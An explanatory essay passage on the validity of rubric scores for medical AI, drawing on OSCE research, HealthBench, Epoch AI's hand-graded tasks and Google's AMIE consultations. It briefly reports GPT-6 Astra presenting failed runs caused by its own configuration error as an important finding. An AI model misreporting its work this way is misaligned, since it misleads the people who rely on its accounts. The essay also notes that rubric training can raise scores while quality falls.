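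A verdict on a whole group is also harder to check than separate verdicts. If a response fails the emergency group, a developer cannot tell from the verdict whether it left out the call or the warning not to drive. One overall score gives even less detail.

### Who decides that a remedy works?

The tests of ProRubric, Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor all rely on model graders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the main grader in the ProRubric experiments and had also written the groups. Using another model to write the groups changed appropriateness by less than two points. Measured against physicians' verdicts in HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a macro F1 of 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

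The choice of grader can change the conclusion. Two grader models compared answers from the trained and untrained versions of a model without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each grader preferred the untrained version on medical prompts, excluding ties and inconsistent choices.

| Grader | Untrained model preferred to separate criteria | Untrained model preferred to ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
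| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 93.6% | 80.2% |

Both graders' choices suggest that ProRubric is better than adding up separate criteria. The graders disagree about whether training with ProRubric is better than not training on rubrics.

All three methods were also developed on model-written rubrics, with physicians' rubrics used only to test the trained models. The methods might work differently on rubrics like HealthBench's, which typically have 11 criteria instead of about 30. Hiding half of a short rubric leaves only five or six criteria, and a physician is less likely than a model to write the same requirement several times. Automatically repairing a physician's rubric would also let a model overrule the physician, so a clinician would need to review the changes.

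## Does a rubric score measure what it claims?

Two grader models gave conflicting results on whether training with ProRubric had made a model's medical answers better or worse. A third grader would not settle whether the answers help the people who read them. A rubric score supports a claim about helpfulness only if several assumptions hold.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the reasoning from a test score to a decision into four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains these steps for medical exams. The table applies the steps to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

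| Step | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A response that scores 0.85 is better than one that scores 0.50 | Experts agree on the criteria and weights, and graders apply them correctly |
| Generalization | The chatbot's average would be about the same with similar prompts and other competent graders | A broad sample of prompts and a high dependability coefficient |
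| Extrapolation | A chatbot with a higher average gives real patients better advice | Higher scores go with better advice in real conversations, or with better health afterward |
| Decision | The hospital should use a chatbot that scores at least 0.80 | Patients do better than they would with a different cutoff or no chatbot |

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, compares the steps to the spans of a bridge and advises researchers to look for the weakest points. Using thousands of prompts can make the generalization step very secure without strengthening the extrapolation step.

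Evidence that a test works for one use may not support using it for another. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help, but it is still useful for men who already have a diagnosis. Similarly, a rubric that ranks existing models sensibly may be a poor training reward, since training on a rubric can raise the score while overall quality falls.

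*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* applies all four steps to a checklist for setting up a surgical robot. More than 50 experts had agreed on the checklist's content, and independent examiners scored it consistently. But the scores were only modestly related to an established measure of robotic skill. The paper concludes that the evidence supports using the checklist to give trainees feedback but not to accredit surgeons.

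### Errors that start with scoring

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) look at criteria that bundle several requirements and argue that a physician's criterion can be medically correct but still measure badly. Suppose a 6-point criterion requires a response to name "at least one of" three dangerous causes of chest pain. A response that names one gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if each cause were a separate 2-point criterion. If the criterion instead requires "all of" the causes, a response that names two gets nothing, but it would get 4 points from separate criteria.

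Splitting the bundled criteria in HealthBench Professional and regrading the same responses from six models lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model and grader, but did not change the ranking of the models. On a mental health benchmark, splitting raised most scores slightly, because many of its bundled criteria were penalties.

A change of this size could still decide whether a model meets a hospital's cutoff of 0.80. But it doesn't show which version of the rubric is right. Dixit and Hosseini note that "at least one of" may be what the physician intended.

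*GAPS* (2025) is a medical benchmark that derives its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. It raises a different objection to HealthBench's scoring, which is that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion counts for more than another. A link to a guideline would make a criterion easier to defend, but it would not show that patients benefit when a response meets it.

Yeates and McCray (2024) point out in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* that errors in scoring carry over into every later step. In their simulated OSCEs, adjusting for examiner strictness removed up to 71% of the error when schools had different standards, but it barely helped or made scores less accurate when schools had the same standard.

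### Do exam scores predict what doctors do?

Medical educators have had decades to test extrapolation. *Reliability & Validity of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Al Ghaithi, 2016) combined 49 studies of doctors and residents. OSCE scores had an average correlation of 0.46 with the other measures researchers used as a standard. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, about 65% of candidates in the top half on the OSCE would also be in the top half on the other measure, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

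Part of the shortfall comes from unreliable scores. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.70 in these studies. If the other measures were equally reliable, then even two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only about 0.70, and the correlation without measurement error would be:

corrected correlation = 0.46 ÷ √(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.66

This suggests that OSCEs measure something related to what the other standards measure, but not the same thing. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular exam. A correlation with another exam is weaker evidence about patient care than a correlation with what doctors do at work.

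*What counts as validity evidence?* (2014) reviewed 217 studies of simulation-based tests and found that 94% compared scores with another variable, most often the candidates' level of training. Fewer than 10% examined the consequences of testing. Comparing scores with training level is an easy test to pass, because senior doctors differ from students in many ways besides skill. A score for sounding confident would probably rise with training too. Checklists can still fail this test, since experts sometimes score lower than trainees.

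A more direct approach is to compare the same doctors in an exam and at work. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, had four simulated patients consult general practitioners during normal working hours. Later, the researchers tested the doctors on the same four cases, played by different people, and asked the doctors to do their best. Because the cases were the same, a difference between the scores cannot come from one set being harder. The comparison separates competence, which *Competence and performance* (1990) defines as what a doctor is capable of doing, from performance, which is what the doctor does from day to day.

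Rethans and van Boven (1987), in *Simulated patients in general practice*, compared how doctors handled a case in practice and on a written test. Three simulated patients, whom doctors could not tell from real ones, visited 48 general practitioners with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Two months later, the same doctors completed a written version of the case. The total scores were similar, but a closer analysis showed that the doctors did significantly better with the simulated patients and took more unnecessary steps on paper, where an extra test takes no time or money. The study covered only one common condition, but it shows that doctors can get similar total scores in both settings while behaving differently.

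In the Cambridge Model, a later proposal by Rethans and colleagues, performance depends on competence, personal influences such as health, and system influences such as facilities and time. A chatbot doesn't get tired, but its usefulness also depends on outside influences, such as whether the user describes the symptoms well and reads far enough to see the advice to call an ambulance.

### What does an OSCE checklist measure?

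In *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley (2008) doubts that a checklist total has a clear meaning even within the exam. A checklist often mixes items that require medical knowledge with items that any student can memorize, such as asking when the symptoms started. A low score could therefore come from poor knowledge, clinical skills or reasoning, and the total doesn't show which.

A high score can be just as ambiguous. Chumley imagines two students who see a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and changes in vision because something the patient said suggests a migraine. The other asks every patient these questions. Both get the marks, although only the first is reasoning about the case.

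Chumley suggests testing a skill separately from the knowledge it depends on. For example, students could read about smoking and weight loss before counseling two patients, and examiners could then score only how they counsel. Chumley expects this to make scores more consistent between the two cases, but the article is an essay and reports no experiment. Chumley would keep simulated patients but either abandon checklists or supplement them with other measures.

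The headache example applies to chatbots. A model might earn the 10 points for criterion A on the chest-pain prompt because it recognized a possible heart attack, or because it tells nearly everyone to call an ambulance. The score would be the same in both cases. A second prompt describing muscle soreness after exercise could separate them, if its rubric deducted points for sending the user to an emergency department.

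### When models outscore physicians

OpenAI had physicians write their own responses to HealthBench conversations and graded them with the same rubrics as the models' responses. Some physicians worked without AI, while others could see models' responses and try to improve them. The unaided physicians generally scored lower than the models, especially on completeness and accuracy. Physicians could improve older models' responses, but they did not consistently improve those from the newest models of April 2025.

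The models' answers may have been better, or the rubrics may reward details that busy experts leave out. The chest-pain rubric shows how large this second effect could be. With ten extra details worth 2 points each, a long response can score 0.75 without telling the person to call an ambulance. A physician who writes only "Call an ambulance now and don't drive" meets criteria A, B and D and scores 17 of the 40 points, or 0.43.

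Physicians tend to write less than models. In *WHBench*, a women's health benchmark (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. In ClinConsensus, physicians' own answers met only about a third of the criteria. But the experts who wrote EuroExec's checklists met almost all of the criteria in their own answers, so knowing what the list contains seems to help a lot.

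The results for physicians who saw a model's response also suggest that missing knowledge does not fully explain why physicians working alone scored below the older models. Physicians who improved those models' responses must have known something the responses lacked or recognized something wrong with them, so they had knowledge that the rubrics rewarded.

The physicians' lower accuracy scores seem to favor the other explanation, but they are hard to interpret. An accuracy criterion can require a response to state a correct fact, so a short response can lose points without containing an error. About three-quarters of HealthBench's points reward including something. But omissions are sometimes real failures, because a patient who is never told which symptoms are dangerous is worse off even if the physician knew them.

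Both explanations are probably partly true. The table describes three experiments that could help to separate them.

| Experiment | If the models' answers were better | If the rubrics reward details that experts omit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a random half of the physicians that graders will reward full coverage, and give everyone plenty of time | Their scores change little | Their scores rise toward the models' |
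| Count only criteria that would change what the user should do | The models keep their lead | Most of the lead disappears |
| Have other physicians choose between responses of similar length without a rubric | They prefer the models' responses | They have no clear preference, or prefer the physicians' |

The first experiment uses the instruction that McIlroy and colleagues gave to medical students. None of the three experiments would show whether the additional details help patients. To find out, researchers could give the responses to members of the public and check whether they understand what to do and how soon to do it.

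The length adjustment that *InclusionMed* describes for HealthBench Professional reduces how much padding can raise a score, but a short response still gets no points for a detail it leaves out.

### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests models on the work its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a human colleague. Because the test tasks are close to the job itself, it is much easier to extrapolate from the results to performance on the job.

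*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. The two best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. They may have earned most of their points on the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

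A model's work can satisfy many criteria and still contain a serious mistake. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

A second round in November tested newer versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index alone would not have shown this difference, which mattered to Epoch. No model met the employee standard on any task.

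The size of that gap is uncertain because it was measured on only 11 tasks. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Epoch's tasks also reflect one organization's needs, and another employer might see a different gap or none.

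Hand-graded scores also need a validity argument, because Epoch's staff used a rubric too. A score of 82% might mean that a person can fix the work in ten minutes or that they have to start again. Recording how long repairs took would better show what the extra 17 points are worth.

### OSCEs for medical AI

Google has tested its medical AI system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), in simulated consultations modeled on the OSCE. Unlike HealthBench, these tests require the system to ask for the information it needs. Physicians see patients in the same scenarios, and graders score AMIE and the physicians in the same way.

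*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Each scenario had three visits, about two days apart, so that treatment plans had to change as new information appeared. Specialist physicians judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than the primary care physicians', and its choice of tests and treatments more precise. All visits took place by text chat, which may have put the primary care physicians at a disadvantage because they are more used to speaking with patients.

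In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 new scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of ten primary care physicians by video call. Twenty other physicians graded the recordings using general rating scales and a 20-point checklist written for each scenario.

| Measure | AMIE | Physicians |
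|---|---|---|
| Checklist, overall | 83% | 68% |
| Checklist, history-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist, clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Checklist, treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Checklist, observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 90% |

The largest gap between AMIE and the physicians was in observation and examination. AMIE systematically guided patients through physical examinations, whereas the physicians often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues say that further research is needed on whether the extra examinations are necessary and worth the patient's time. If they are not, this part of the checklist gives credit for examinations that do little for the patient.

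Thoroughness on the checklist can't easily explain the difference in diagnosis, because each scenario had a correct answer that did not depend on how many items a doctor covered. Consultations also averaged about nine minutes for both AMIE and the physicians. The difference in diagnosis is better evidence of clinical ability than a HealthBench score, although it stopped being statistically significant when a correct answer anywhere in the first three diagnoses counted.

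The actors add a perspective that expert graders lack. They preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition and tended to prefer the physicians for building rapport, though the difference in rapport was not significant. Graders' comments revealed errors that a high average score could hide. AMIE did not notice when a patient moved the wrong knee during one examination, and in other consultations it failed to advise on warning signs.

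The study still left out much of ordinary practice. The physicians had to keep their cameras off so that their appearance would not influence the comparison. The scenarios excluded children, hospital inpatients, skin conditions and intimate examinations. Real patients, unlike actors following a script with a known diagnosis, may forget a symptom, have two illnesses at once or ignore the advice. The study also ended with the consultation, so nobody could observe whether the treatment plan would have worked.

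### From scores to decisions and outcomes

Even a score that predicts real performance may be a poor basis for a decision. In WHBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average score (67.1% and 66.8%), so a hospital that looked only at the averages would have no reason to prefer either. But 27.0% of Claude's responses failed at least one of two general safety criteria, which covered unsafe advice and unsafe omissions, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main grader and may have favored its own responses, which weakens the safety comparison.

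Comparing scores with past decisions is not enough to validate a cutoff. *The GP tests of competence assessment* (Jayaweera, Potts and colleagues, 2018) examined how the scores of 153 British general practitioners under investigation by their regulator related to the final decisions about their fitness to practice. The doctors took an OSCE, a simulated surgery and a knowledge test. Because these tests were part of the investigation, we would expect some relationship between scores and decisions even if the decisions were wrong. Later information about patients' safety would be a more independent check.

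Neither HealthBench's physician comparison nor Google's simulated consultations links rubric scores to the health of real patients. Nagda and colleagues cite early studies in real clinics that support the safety and usefulness of text-based medical AI, but a system can be safe in a clinic without its rubric score predicting how much it helps. Barsuk and colleagues' studies of catheter courses come closer to showing a link, since bloodstream infections fell after doctors trained to a checklist standard. But those results concern the training as a whole and do not show that doctors with higher checklist scores caused fewer infections.

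A direct test would need rubric scores and patients' health outcomes for the same conversations. Comparing high-scoring conversations with low-scoring ones would be misleading, because complicated cases may lead to both lower scores and worse health. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to one of two models with different benchmark scores, with clinicians supervising both.

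Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 80% of patients get the right care after using the lower-scoring model and 85% after using the higher-scoring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 patients in each group.
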